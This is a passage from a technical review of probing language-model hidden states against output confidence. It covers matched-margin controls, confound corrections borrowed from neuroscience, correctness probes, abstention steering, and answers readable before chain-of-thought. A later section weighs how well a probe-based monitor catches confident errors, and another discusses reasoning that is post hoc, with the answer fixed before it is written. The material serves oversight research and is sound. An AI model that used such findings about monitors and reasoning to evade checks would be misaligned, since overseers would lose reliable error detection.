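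Training a readout on A and B labels shuffled within each band checks the whole setup. If the letters are balanced, this readout should score about 50% in every band. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shuffled labels separately within each fold and gave the control probe the same penalty on large weights as the real probe.

### Scoring each band

The score in each band should appear next to the highest possible accuracy, which is 1 for greedy choices and the band's average c for sampled ones. In the example, the readout would score as follows:

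| Margin | Accuracy on greedy choices | Highest possible | Accuracy on sampled choices | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The 0.52 looks like failure, but much of the shortfall comes from the random draw. If q is the readout's accuracy on greedy choices, its expected accuracy on sampled choices at a fixed c is

0.5 + (2q − 1)(2c − 1)/2.

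A researcher could solve this for q, but at c = 0.60 that would multiply sampling error by five. Scoring the readout directly against the sign of Δ is more precise and needs no extra data.

Each band's results also need a confidence interval. With 200 low-margin cases in X and 800 in Y, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy on greedy choices is about ±8 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±3 would take around 2,100 low-margin cases in each condition. A small difference in a band with few cases is therefore weak evidence for or against a real difference between the conditions. The share of cases that matching discarded should appear next to the results, so that readers can see how much of the original data the results cover.

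Band-by-band reporting is useful even when the margin is the outcome. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared models' margins on pairs of numbers with different digit counts, such as 8 and 12, and pairs with the same digit count, such as 20 and 30. It matched the pairs on log-distance, which is equal in these examples because both ratios are 1.5. Matching them on the margin would have removed the effect the study was measuring. Margins were significantly larger for pairs with different digit counts in five of six models. The study also counted how many of its six distance bands showed a significant difference.

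### Swapping option letters and order

A readout that predicts the letter A may be detecting the letter or the answer it stands for. Suppose a model uses A for yes and B for no, and a readout predicts its letter 85% of the time. The researcher can reverse the key, so that A means no and B means yes, and apply the same readout without retraining it. If the model's underlying answers stay the same, a readout that detects the letter will still score about 85%, while one that detects the answer will usually predict the wrong letter and score about 15%. A score near 50% suggests that the readout detects a mixture of the two.

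Reversing the key often changes the order of the answers too, so separating letter, order and content takes four versions:

| Version | First option | Second option | Letter for Paris | Position of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Paris | B. Lyon | A | First |
| 2 | A. Lyon | B. Paris | B | Second |
| 3 | B. Paris | A. Lyon | B | First |
| 4 | B. Lyon | A. Paris | A | Second |

If the model prefers Paris in all four versions, it chooses each letter twice and each position twice. A readout that gets the chosen letter right in all four versions can't be relying on position or content alone.

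The versions also show how much of a margin comes from bias. Suppose Δ is 3 in version 1 and −1 in version 2. If evidence and bias simply add, the evidence for Paris is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the bias towards A in first position is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The other two versions show how much of that bias is towards the letter and how much is towards the position. When the bias is larger than the evidence, the model chooses the same letter in versions 1 and 2 and so gives two different cities. Researchers should report how often this happens.

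The evidence for Paris is the same in both versions, but c is 0.95 in one and 0.73 in the other. Each version should be matched on its own Δ if the claim is about how readable the chosen letter is. The average Δ of 2 is more relevant to a claim about evidence.

Written reasoning raises a similar problem, because a probe may detect the next words rather than the final answer. In most experiments in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe placed just before the model mentioned a candidate answer predicted that mention much better than it predicted the final answer. In one experiment, the final answer was easier to predict.

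### Matched performance in research on awareness

Psychologists studying conscious perception faced a version of this problem. People usually perform better on images they report seeing clearly, so a difference in brain activity between clear and unclear images could reflect awareness or just better performance. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham used metacontrast masking, in which a second shape shown near a target makes the target harder to see. They created conditions in which people identified the target equally well but reported different levels of awareness, then compared brain activity across those conditions.

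The match depended on the measure of performance. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the experiment and found that the difference in awareness disappeared when they used a forced-choice task free of response bias. Matching on output confidence can mislead in the same way when a bias toward one letter has inflated some of the margins.

Research on metacognition, which includes people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, has a closely related problem. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that the same person seems to have better insight on an easy task than on a hard one. In the extreme case, someone who is purely guessing cannot know which guesses were right. Researchers can either adjust the difficulty until performance is equal or model the effect of performance.

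The model they favour starts with d′, a measure, in units of internal noise, of how well someone distinguishes two stimuli. It then calculates meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 70% of d′, then 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was lost before the person rated their confidence.

For readouts, the equivalent is to estimate τ in each condition by fitting Φ(|Δ|/τ) to the accuracies. In the two-condition example, both estimates would be close to 2, despite overall accuracies of 0.90 and 0.66. Fitting uses every case and can help when the overlap is small, but it relies on the noise model. A biased readout, or noise that changes with the margin, would distort the estimates. Modelling hasn't fully solved the problem in psychology either. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*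 (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures and found many strong dependencies on task performance.

### Confounds in decoding brain images

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain images much as researchers train probes on hidden states. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, warned that this method is vulnerable to confounds that older analyses remove. In their case study, the classifier identified which of two rules a person was following, but reaction times also differed between the rules. When they removed the part of brain activity that reaction time could explain, the classifier no longer beat chance in many of the brain regions where it had succeeded.

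Classification accuracy is especially vulnerable to confounds because it doesn't show the direction of a difference. *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* (Woolgar, Golland and Bode, 2014) discusses this problem. If one person is slower with rule A and another is slower with rule B, the differences in activity tend to cancel in a group average, but a classifier can use them in both people. The same could happen with language models. If one prompt raises margins in some models and lowers them in others, the average margins for the prompts may match while a separate probe for each model still identifies the prompt from confidence. Confidence therefore has to be matched within each model.

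Such individual signals can be widespread. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* divided the brain into 200 regions and decoded reaction time from 13.0% of them at the group level. The figure rose to 43.5% when it included every region where decoding worked in at least one of 36 people, even after correction for all 7,200 tests.

In a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *fMRI More Voxels More Problems*, Todd and colleagues limit their warning to claims that a brain region represents some information. They do not object to claims that the region's activity predicts behaviour.

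Snoek and colleagues later tested two common corrections on the brain-size problem described earlier, using scans of 217 people. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5, so controlling for it should have made the classifier worse. They first dropped people from the sample until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated. This removed 46% of the sample for one type of scan, but the classifier often scored higher than before.

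To see why, they ran 1,000 simulations and examined the one with the largest increase, in which accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801. Classifiers trained on the retained cases misclassified 20% of those cases and 75% of the discarded ones. They deliberately chose an extreme example, but the discarded cases were also harder to classify in the real scans.

The same risk would arise with a correctness probe if a researcher discarded confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones until confidence no longer predicted correctness. Matching two conditions on margin is safer, provided the researcher discards cases at random among those with the same condition, margin band and preferred letter. The remaining cases are then a fair sample of their group, although the overall score is still calculated on an artificial mix of groups. The researcher can easily check this by testing the readout on the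 discarded cases. Within each group, its accuracy should be about the same on the discarded and remaining cases.

The other correction was to predict each scan feature from brain size with a regression and subtract the prediction. Doing this on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test cases pushed performance below chance. In simulated data with no real signal, accuracy fell to 0% when the confound matched the label perfectly and there were 1,000 features.

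This happens because the regression leaves almost no correlation between each feature and the label across the whole dataset. If a feature is slightly positively correlated with the label in the training cases, it must be negatively correlated with it in the test cases, so the classifier learns a rule that fails. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the loss of decoding in the reaction-time study. When Woolgar and colleagues controlled for reaction time while estimating the activity patterns, they found widespread decoding.

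Fitting the regression on only the training cases, then applying it to both the training and test sets, brought performance in the simulations back to chance. *Family lexicon* used this method to remove the effect of name length from brain responses to familiar people and places. In the published version of their study, Snoek and colleagues concluded that this was the only method they tested that seemed to control for confounds properly.

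Hidden states have thousands of entries, so regressing out confidence on the whole dataset could be badly biased when confidence is correlated with the label. Even the corrected version removes only linear traces of confidence, and a nonlinear probe might recover the rest. When the label is the greedy choice, the regression should remove |Δ| rather than Δ, because removing Δ would take out much of the signal that the readout is meant to detect.

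### What remains unknown at equal confidence

A readout that scores 95% at matched margins has recovered which of the two tokens the model favors. It may contain no information beyond the output, because the sign of Δ also identifies the favored token.

A probe can recover the right answer from the hidden states behind a model's mistakes even when those states contain no more information about the answer than the output logits do. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the first candidate's logit is always 0, and the second's is −1 when the second answer is right and −2 when the first is. The model always chooses the first. A probe on a state that records the right answer would be correct on every error, but the logits also identify the right answer, since the margin between them is 1 on errors and 2 otherwise.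 Among decisions with the same margin, the probe would therefore add no information about the answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the final hidden state with the logits directly in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Each prompt assigned tasks to six names, then asked for one name's task after some distracting text. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of 25 candidate tasks. On 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. Their log losses differed by 0.007 nats, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. With just 20 training examples per candidate, the test could have missed a modest advantage for either source.

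Comparing answers to the same question removes differences between questions that remain when only the margins are matched. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) made this comparison for a correctness probe, using questions whose ten sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. Within a question, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but its AUROC was lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset. Scoring each answer by how many of the ten samples gave it worked about as well as the probe.

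## What correctness probes find beyond output confidence

A correctness probe and a model's output confidence often identify the same wrong answers, and comparing their AUROCs doesn't show how much they overlap. To measure the overlap, a researcher can subtract the part that confidence predicts from both the correctness label and the probe's score, then check how strongly the remainders are related. In the largest set of such measurements, this removes more than half of the relationship between label and score on average. How much remains depends on the model and on how much of its output the researcher counts as confidence.

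### Partial correlation and residualized labels

The measurements come from a preprint that a single independent researcher released in April 2026 and later revised. No other group appears to have replicated it. The model reads Wikipedia articles rather than two-option questions, and a probe uses one of the model's hidden states to predict the model's log loss on the next token. This loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

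The method has four steps:

1. Record each token's loss, the model's top probability at that point, and the norm (overall length) of the hidden state.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts loss from the top probability and the norm, and subtract its prediction. The remainder, or residual, is positive when the model did worse than its confidence suggested.
3. Label positive residuals 1 and the rest 0, and train a linear probe on these residualized labels.
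4. On new text, compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing the part of each that the top probability and the norm explain.

Step 4 gives a partial correlation. With a single control z, the partial correlation between x and y is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. Let x be the probe's score, y the loss, and z the model's uncertainty, meaning 1 minus its top probability. Suppose loss and uncertainty have a correlation of 0.60. A probe that recovers only uncertainty, with a little noise, might have a correlation of 0.90 with uncertainty and 0.54 with loss. Its partial correlation is zero, because 0.54 is exactly 0.90 × 0.60. A second probe with correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 has a partial correlation of 0.30. The raw correlations with loss are almost the same, but only the second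 probe has found anything beyond uncertainty.

### How much survives the controls

In the first version of the preprint, the correlation for the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) fell from 0.549 to 0.282 once the author controlled for top probability and norm. Across 13 models, the controls removed 57.7% of the raw correlation on average. The revised version gives 60.3% for 14 models, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. It also compares different controls on three models:

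| Control | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Top probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, through a small neural network | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Top probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because a correlation doesn't divide neatly into a part due to confidence and a part due to something else. For example, controlling for norm raised the Pythia correlation, so norm's share would be negative.

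The last row, which adds entropy, matters most. Like the top probability, entropy is a property of the output, but it also reflects how the remaining probability is spread. Adding it cuts the Qwen correlation to 0.103, less than a sixth of the raw figure. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.40 and turns out to be wrong. If two other tokens share the remaining 0.60 equally, the loss is 1.2. If 6,000 tokens do, the loss is 9.2. A probe that detects how many continuations are plausible can therefore predict loss at a fixed top probability without any information about which token is right.

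The author also tried a stricter control, training a small neural network to predict the same labels from the model's last hidden state, then controlling for its prediction along with top probability and norm. If the middle-layer probe were only picking up information that reaches the output, this should have removed the correlation. In GPT-2 124M, a correlation of 0.099 remained in the first version and 0.140 in the revision. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 0.13 remained, and widening the network from 64 units to 512 made no difference.

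The preprint's conclusion that output-side predictors can't recover this remainder goes too far for Qwen. Controlling for entropy, a single number computed from the output, left a smaller correlation (0.103) than controlling for the trained network's prediction. The network evidently failed to extract some information from the last state, so its failure to recover the remainder isn't good evidence that the information was absent. A better test would control for the network's prediction and entropy together.

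In the first version of the paper, the correlation left after the last-layer control rose from 0.099 to 0.174 as GPT-2 grew from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The author inferred that larger models discard more information about their own errors at the output. The revised figures for the four sizes are 0.140, 0.127, 0.151 and 0.084, which show no such trend and so don't support that inference.

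### The circularity objection

The method uses top probability and norm both to build the label and to evaluate the probe, which could be circular. If the true relationship between confidence and loss is curved, a linear fit leaves a pattern in the residuals that depends only on confidence. The probe could learn this pattern, and a second linear correction might not remove it.

The neural-network row in the table is the most direct check for curvature, because a network can fit a curve. The correlation did not fall in any of the three models, so curvature in these two controls is unlikely to explain the result. The correlation rose slightly, which can happen when a control removes noise from the loss.

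The author's other checks rule out different problems. Fitting the regression on separate documents left GPT-2's correlation at 0.288, so the regression was not overfitting. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on GPT-2, so the scoring method alone did not produce the correlation. After removing confidence, the scores of probes that started from different random weights had a correlation of 0.991 with each other, but they would also correlate if the probes had all learned the same artefact.

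The author also argues that an artefact of the label should appear in every model, whereas the probe works on some models and fails on others. But models may differ in how easily a linear probe can decode their confidence, which weakens this argument.

A further check gives mixed support. Probes trained on Wikipedia still worked on C4, a large collection of web text, with partial correlations of 0.19 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.16 for Mistral 7B. Probes trained and tested on C4 scored about zero for most models, although Phi-3 Mini reached 0.223. The author counts the failures as evidence that the label doesn't create a signal by itself. But the failures also show that the method can miss a signal that is demonstrably there, and the preprint gives no way to predict when this will happen.

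### Differences between models

With top probability and norm as controls, the partial correlation was 0.313 for Mistral 7B, 0.300 for Phi-3 Mini, and between 0.21 and 0.28 for Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It was 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. More flexible probes did not bring the low values up to the level of the other models. A neural-network probe with tuned settings reached at most 0.147 on the 3B model.

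The preprint attributes such gaps to architecture, mainly based on results from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with a similar recipe. The two Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored 0.105 and 0.106. A third run with that layout, trained on a deduplicated version of the text, scored 0.100. The other six models scored between 0.208 and 0.382.

The pattern is clear, but eight models are too few to explain it. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from the data which of the two matters, or whether either does. The author reports a p-value of 0.036 because, of the 28 possible pairs of models, this one gives the largest gap. Some pair always will, so the p-value means little if the author chose the grouping after seeing the results. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and hidden dimensions, yet score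 0.313 and 0.093. The author accepts that the training recipe also matters.

Scores from earlier in training make the Pythia contrast look less stable:

| Training step | Pythia 1B (16 layers, 8 heads) | Pythia 1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

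The preprint calls a model healthy if it scores 0.21 or above. By that standard, the 1.4B model was healthy at step 64,000 and the 1B model was not at step 128,000. The 1.4B model does score lower at most later checkpoints, but whether a single finished model counts as healthy could depend on when its training stopped.

Scores also depend on how much training data the probe gets. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the correlation stayed near 0.15 until the probe had about 450 training tokens for each entry in the hidden state. It rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per entry and 0.248 at 1,000, and was still climbing. Gemma 3 1B's score, by contrast, may overstate what the probe learned. It was the highest of any model in the first version, at 0.388, but an untrained random probe scored 0.213 on the same states.

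### What carries over to two-token decisions

The preprint doesn't test decisions between two tokens, so applying its results to them is an inference. With only two candidates and confidence c in the chosen one, the loss on the right answer is −ln c if the model chose correctly and −ln(1 − c) if it didn't. At c = 0.90 these are 0.11 and 2.30. Among decisions with the same confidence, loss has two possible values, so predicting it is the same as predicting correctness.

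With two candidates, adding entropy to a rank-based control that already includes confidence c changes nothing. Entropy equals −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), which falls steadily as c rises from 0.5 to 1, so ranking decisions by entropy exactly reverses their ranking by confidence.

The part of the open-vocabulary signal that comes from the number of plausible continuations therefore has no counterpart in a two-way choice. This makes the bottom row of the controls table (0.211, 0.103 and 0.035) a better guide than the rows above it. To compare those figures with the AUROCs in other studies, let π be the share of wrong answers among decisions with equal confidence. The rank correlation between a probe's score and correctness is then

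ρ = √(12π(1 − π)) × (AUROC − 0.5).

For a calibrated model at c = 0.75, π is 0.25 and the square root is 1.5. The three correlations would then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.64, 0.57 and 0.52. At c = 0.95, where errors are rarer, a correlation of 0.103 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.64. These conversions are crude because the original correlations pool tokens at every confidence level, but they suggest that a probe would do slightly to moderately better than guessing among equally confident decisions.

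Residualized labels also have a weakness in the two-way case. Suppose a model is calibrated and its confidence c is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If a researcher regresses loss on c and labels each decision by the sign of the residual, every right answer gets a 0 and every wrong answer gets a 1, except wrong answers with c below about 0.53, which also get a 0. The label is almost identical to correctness, so it still varies with confidence, and 40% of decisions at c = 0.60 get a 1 compared with only 5% at c = 0.95. A probe can therefore still score well on the label by recovering confidence.

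Thresholding the residual has restored the dependence on confidence that the regression removed. The same thing may have happened in the open-vocabulary experiments, which would help explain why the probes there still overlapped so heavily with top probability. Keeping the residual as a number avoids the problem. The target is then 1 for an error or 0 for a right answer, minus the calibrated probability of an error. At c = 0.90, it is −0.10 for a right answer and 0.90 for a wrong one. Its average is zero at every level of confidence, so recovering c does not help a regression probe predict it.

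### Code that passes or fails its tests

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* compares probes with output confidence on programs that two models wrote for MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. A program counts as correct if it passes its tests. The probe averages the hidden states over all tokens of the finished program and scores that average along the direction from the mean for failing programs to the mean for passing ones. The AUROCs compare only attempts at the same problem.

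| Model | Attempts | Problems | Probe | Best confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 95 | 19 | 0.842 | 0.838 (low token entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (left to right) | 448 | 56 | 0.677 | 0.703 (log-probability of the program) |

The probe and entropy are tied on DiffuCoder. Each of the 19 problems has five attempts, which gives either four or six pairs of a passing and a failing program. Reversing the ranking of a single pair changes the average AUROC by at least 0.009, more than twice the gap between the probe and entropy. The probe also had a small unfair advantage, because the study chose its best layer using the same scores it reports.

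The probe's lead depends on the choice of baseline here too. DiffuCoder's other confidence measure is the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of the finished program when they are hidden and the model is run again. Its AUROC was 0.798, so a study that used only this baseline would have reported a lead of 0.044 for the probe.

Neither comparison shows whether the probe adds information beyond confidence, since the study doesn't combine the two predictors. Two predictors with the same AUROC may make the same mistakes or completely different ones. A partial correlation or a joint regression on the same attempts could distinguish these cases, although the estimate would be very imprecise with 19 problems.

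The study gives evidence that DiffuCoder's probe detects more than coding style. It tested the probe on programs with small edits, such as replacing < with <=, and compared programs that passed the tests with programs that had the same kind of edit but failed. The AUROC was 0.670 on 392 edited MBPP+ programs and 0.692 on 334 from another benchmark, HumanEval+. The study reports no confidence scores for the edited programs, so output confidence might separate passing programs from failing ones equally well.

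### Confidence and abstention

A model's internal state can hold more information about its confidence than its output reveals, yet predict correctness no better than the output does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how models decide whether to answer or abstain. They gave each question in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, four answer options and recorded each model's confidence before offering "abstain" as a fifth.

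GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it couldn't abstain. Its raw confidence was far too high, and the researchers divided its logits by 4.1 to calibrate it. But its confidence still separated correct answers from incorrect ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. This leaves little room for any probe to predict correctness better than confidence does.

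GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions when given the option. Calibrated confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or question wording did. In all four models, the confidence the model stated in words also helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence, although it was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran's separate study of stated confidence, described earlier, found the same pattern.

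Kumaran and colleagues also decoded hidden states at the last token before the answer. They conclude that calibrated confidence and stated confidence each reflect only part of a richer internal signal. Given the results for stated confidence, some of the extra information may be about the model's tendency to answer rather than its chance of being right.

A steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B fits this reading. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting direction can't reflect a difference in correctness. Between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering along this direction, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the questions the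 model answered fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers estimate that 67.1% of this effect passed through a shift in output confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. The model always produced its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "abstain" was more probable than every real answer. Measuring how those probabilities moved is therefore close to measuring the decision itself, which makes the 67.1% figure less informative than it looks. The experiment is good evidence that the direction influences abstention, but it doesn't show that the state contains information about correctness beyond the output.

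### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the baseline. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation is 0.240 with two controls and falls to 0.103 when entropy is added. DiffuCoder's probe leads the confidence baseline by 0.044 or 0.004, depending on the confidence measure. In the looped-model study, much of the probe's initial gain arose because the baseline left out question difficulty.

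The probe's position also matters. In the preprint, the probe reads the state just before the next token, and in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, it reads the state just before the answer. In the code study, the probe reads states from a finished program, so both it and the confidence measures can use every token. A mistake in the tenth line can affect the probabilities of later lines, which may be one reason entropy did so well in that study. A probe placed before the first line would have to predict the mistake rather than detect it, so its score would measure something different.

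Pooling different questions can make a probe look better or worse relative to output confidence, because both score higher when they track question difficulty. Either score could fall more when a study compares attempts at the same problem, so a probe that beats confidence on pooled questions may not beat it within a single problem.

What counts as correct depends on the task. In ordinary text, the correct token is the one the writer used, and a model may have a high loss because several continuations were reasonable. Code is correct if it passes a test suite. On factual questions, a model can be wrong because it learned something false, and its hidden state may then closely resemble its state when it answers correctly.

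### Whether a modest gain helps catch confident errors

A monitor that flags only low-confidence answers will never flag a confident error, so even a weak probe could help. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions at c = 0.95 and gets 500 wrong. Confidence can't rank these decisions. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.60 among them, and its scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the 500 decisions it rates most suspicious will include about 47 errors, compared with 25 in a random 500. The probe takes almost no compute, so it could be worthwhile if a person is going to check 500 answers anyway.

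The probe still misses about 450 of the 500 errors, and nine in ten of its flags are false alarms, so it would be a poor basis for rejecting answers automatically.

The preprint measures the probe's added benefit by using the probe and output confidence separately to flag a fixed share of tokens, then counting the errors that only the probe flagged. It defines an error as a token with above-median loss, so half of all tokens are errors. On GPT-2 124M, 10.3% of errors were flagged only by the probe when each method flagged 10% of tokens, and 14.4% when each flagged 20%.

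Most of that would have happened by chance, because a monitor that flags tokens at random also catches some errors that confidence misses. In the preprint, these random catches come to 8.1% and 13.0%, which leaves the probe an advantage of about 2 percentage points at the first setting and 1.4 at the second.

The random figures also allow a comparison with simply flagging more tokens by confidence. A random monitor that flags 10% of tokens catches 10% of the errors that confidence missed. If that is 8.1% of all errors, confidence missed 81% and caught 19%. The same reasoning gives 35% caught when confidence flags 20% of tokens. Flagging 10% of tokens with each method would catch about 29% of errors and flag up to 20% of tokens, while flagging 20% by confidence alone would catch about 35%. The comparison isn't exact, because the combination flags fewer than 20% of tokens when the two methods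 overlap, but it gives little reason to use the probe for half of the flags.

The author ran the same test on question answering, using probes trained only on Wikipedia text. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was wrong 40% of the time. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of questions, 13.4% of the errors were caught only by the probe. The preprint describes this as about one in seven confident errors, but "confident" here means only that the question was outside the least confident fifth. A monitor that flagged 20% of questions at random would also catch some errors that confidence missed. These would make up 10% of all errors if every question confidence flagged was an error, and 16% if confidence were no better than chance. Without knowing how many errors confidence caught, we can't tell whether 13.4% is better than chance. A probe trained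 on medical questions might do better, but the study didn't test one.

The probes could barely detect errors that were confident in a stronger sense. In the preprint's test on false TruthfulQA answers that models gave with high confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.499 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.568 for Mistral 7B. A monitor independent of confidence would be most valuable for these errors.

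A direction that detects an error also may not be able to fix it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* added its probe direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states during generation. The model's success rate fell from 43.3% without intervention to 38.8% when pushed towards the passing direction and 29.8% when pushed towards the failing one. One likely reason is that programs fail in different ways. A wrong loop condition and a missing update both lower the probe's score, but they need different repairs, and a single direction can't supply both.

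## Reading a decision before the model states it

A model that reasons step by step may write several hundred tokens before it gives its answer. Researchers have trained probes to predict that answer from hidden states at the start of the reasoning or partway through it. Output confidence is harder to define at these positions. The next token is usually an ordinary word such as "We" or "First", so the probabilities of the answer tokens A and B are tiny and are of little use for predicting the final choice. To get a confidence baseline, a researcher has to make the model either answer immediately or finish its reasoning.

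### Forced answers and sampled continuations

A researcher measures the forced-answer probability by cutting off the text at the chosen point, adding a phrase such as "The best answer is: (", and reading the two-way share for A at the next token. This share shows how the model would split its probability between A and B if it had to answer without further reasoning.

The alternative is to let the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point, with the same sampling settings as the original run. The share of these continuations that end in A is called q here. (Earlier sections used q for other quantities, such as a probe's output.)

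The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose the forced-answer probability of A is 0.6 and q is 0.9. The model only leans towards A if it has to answer immediately, but nine out of ten of its completed arguments end in A. This could happen on a sum that the model can't do in one step but nearly always gets right when it writes out the steps.

A researcher can only estimate q. With 50 continuations and a true q of 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 0.04, so most estimates will fall between 0.82 and 0.98. Near q = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.07.

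The final answer depends on the text so far and on random draws the model has yet to make, so the accuracy ceiling for sampled tokens applies here with q in place of p. Over a set of starting points,

accuracy ≤ E[max(q, 1 − q)].

If the model always picks its most probable token, q is 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 1.

Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too high. If q is exactly 0.5, 50 continuations will usually split unevenly, and the larger share will average about 0.56. A researcher can avoid this by using half of the continuations to find the more common answer and the other half to measure how often that answer occurs.

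On average, the ceiling can't fall as the text gets longer. If q is 0.5 and the next sentence will move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the ceiling rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The average of the new q values always equals the old q, and because max(q, 1 − q) is V-shaped, spreading q around its old value can only raise the average ceiling or leave it unchanged.

### Beating a forced answer

With a forced-answer probability of 0.6 and q = 0.9, the forced answer and a good probe both name A, and both are right 90% of the time. But the forced-answer probability has an expected log loss of 0.55 nats, while a probe that gives A a probability of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.33 nats, the lowest possible.

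Accuracy differs only when reasoning tends to reverse the immediate answer. Suppose a second question also has a forced-answer probability of 0.6 but q = 0.2. The forced answer is A on both questions and matches the final answer 55% of the time on average, while the ceiling for the pair is 85%.

A probe can therefore beat the forced answer legitimately. When it does, the state contains usable information about where the reasoning will lead that the model's immediate answer doesn't reveal. No probe can beat q, because q takes account of everything in the text so far. A score above this ceiling by more than sampling error points to leakage, possibly from the choice of position. If a researcher reads the state 5% of the way through each piece of reasoning, that point comes later in longer texts, so the token's position reveals how long the reasoning will be. If long reasoning tends to end in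 B, the probe can use position to help predict the answer.

The forced answer's probabilities may also favour one answer, so for a fair comparison, a researcher should fit a slope and an intercept on the probe's training questions, as with the logit lens. The wording of the added phrase can matter because a model trained to reason at length may respond oddly to an abrupt demand for an answer. Forced answering does have an advantage over a probe, since it runs the extra tokens through the whole network, while a probe usually uses only one layer.

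### Answers readable before any reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes/no questions. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action was socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and check a deduction about the order of three objects.

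The probe read the state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything. Its direction was the mean state for questions the model went on to answer yes minus the mean for those it answered no, computed from 500 training questions per task. The researchers randomized which letter stood for yes, so a preference for one letter can't explain the results.

| Task | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Probe AUROC |
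|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to 11.8 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Sports | 7.4 to 11.2 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Deduction | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models sampled their reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, so scores close to 1 mean that q was close to 0 or 1 on nearly every question. Such scores are strong evidence that the outcome was almost fixed before the reasoning began.

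These results are weaker evidence that the model had already chosen an answer. If a model's reasoning reliably leads to the right answer, q is near 0 or 1 even if the model hasn't worked anything out yet. A probe could then succeed by detecting a feature of the question, such as the mention of an iPhone in a sentence about Iwo Jima. A classifier trained on the question text alone would help test this explanation.

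Cox and colleagues made two checks that resemble a forced-answer baseline, but didn't compare either with the probe on individual questions. In one, they took 50 correct responses for each combination and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. In the other, they measured accuracy with a separate prompt that asked for an answer without reasoning.

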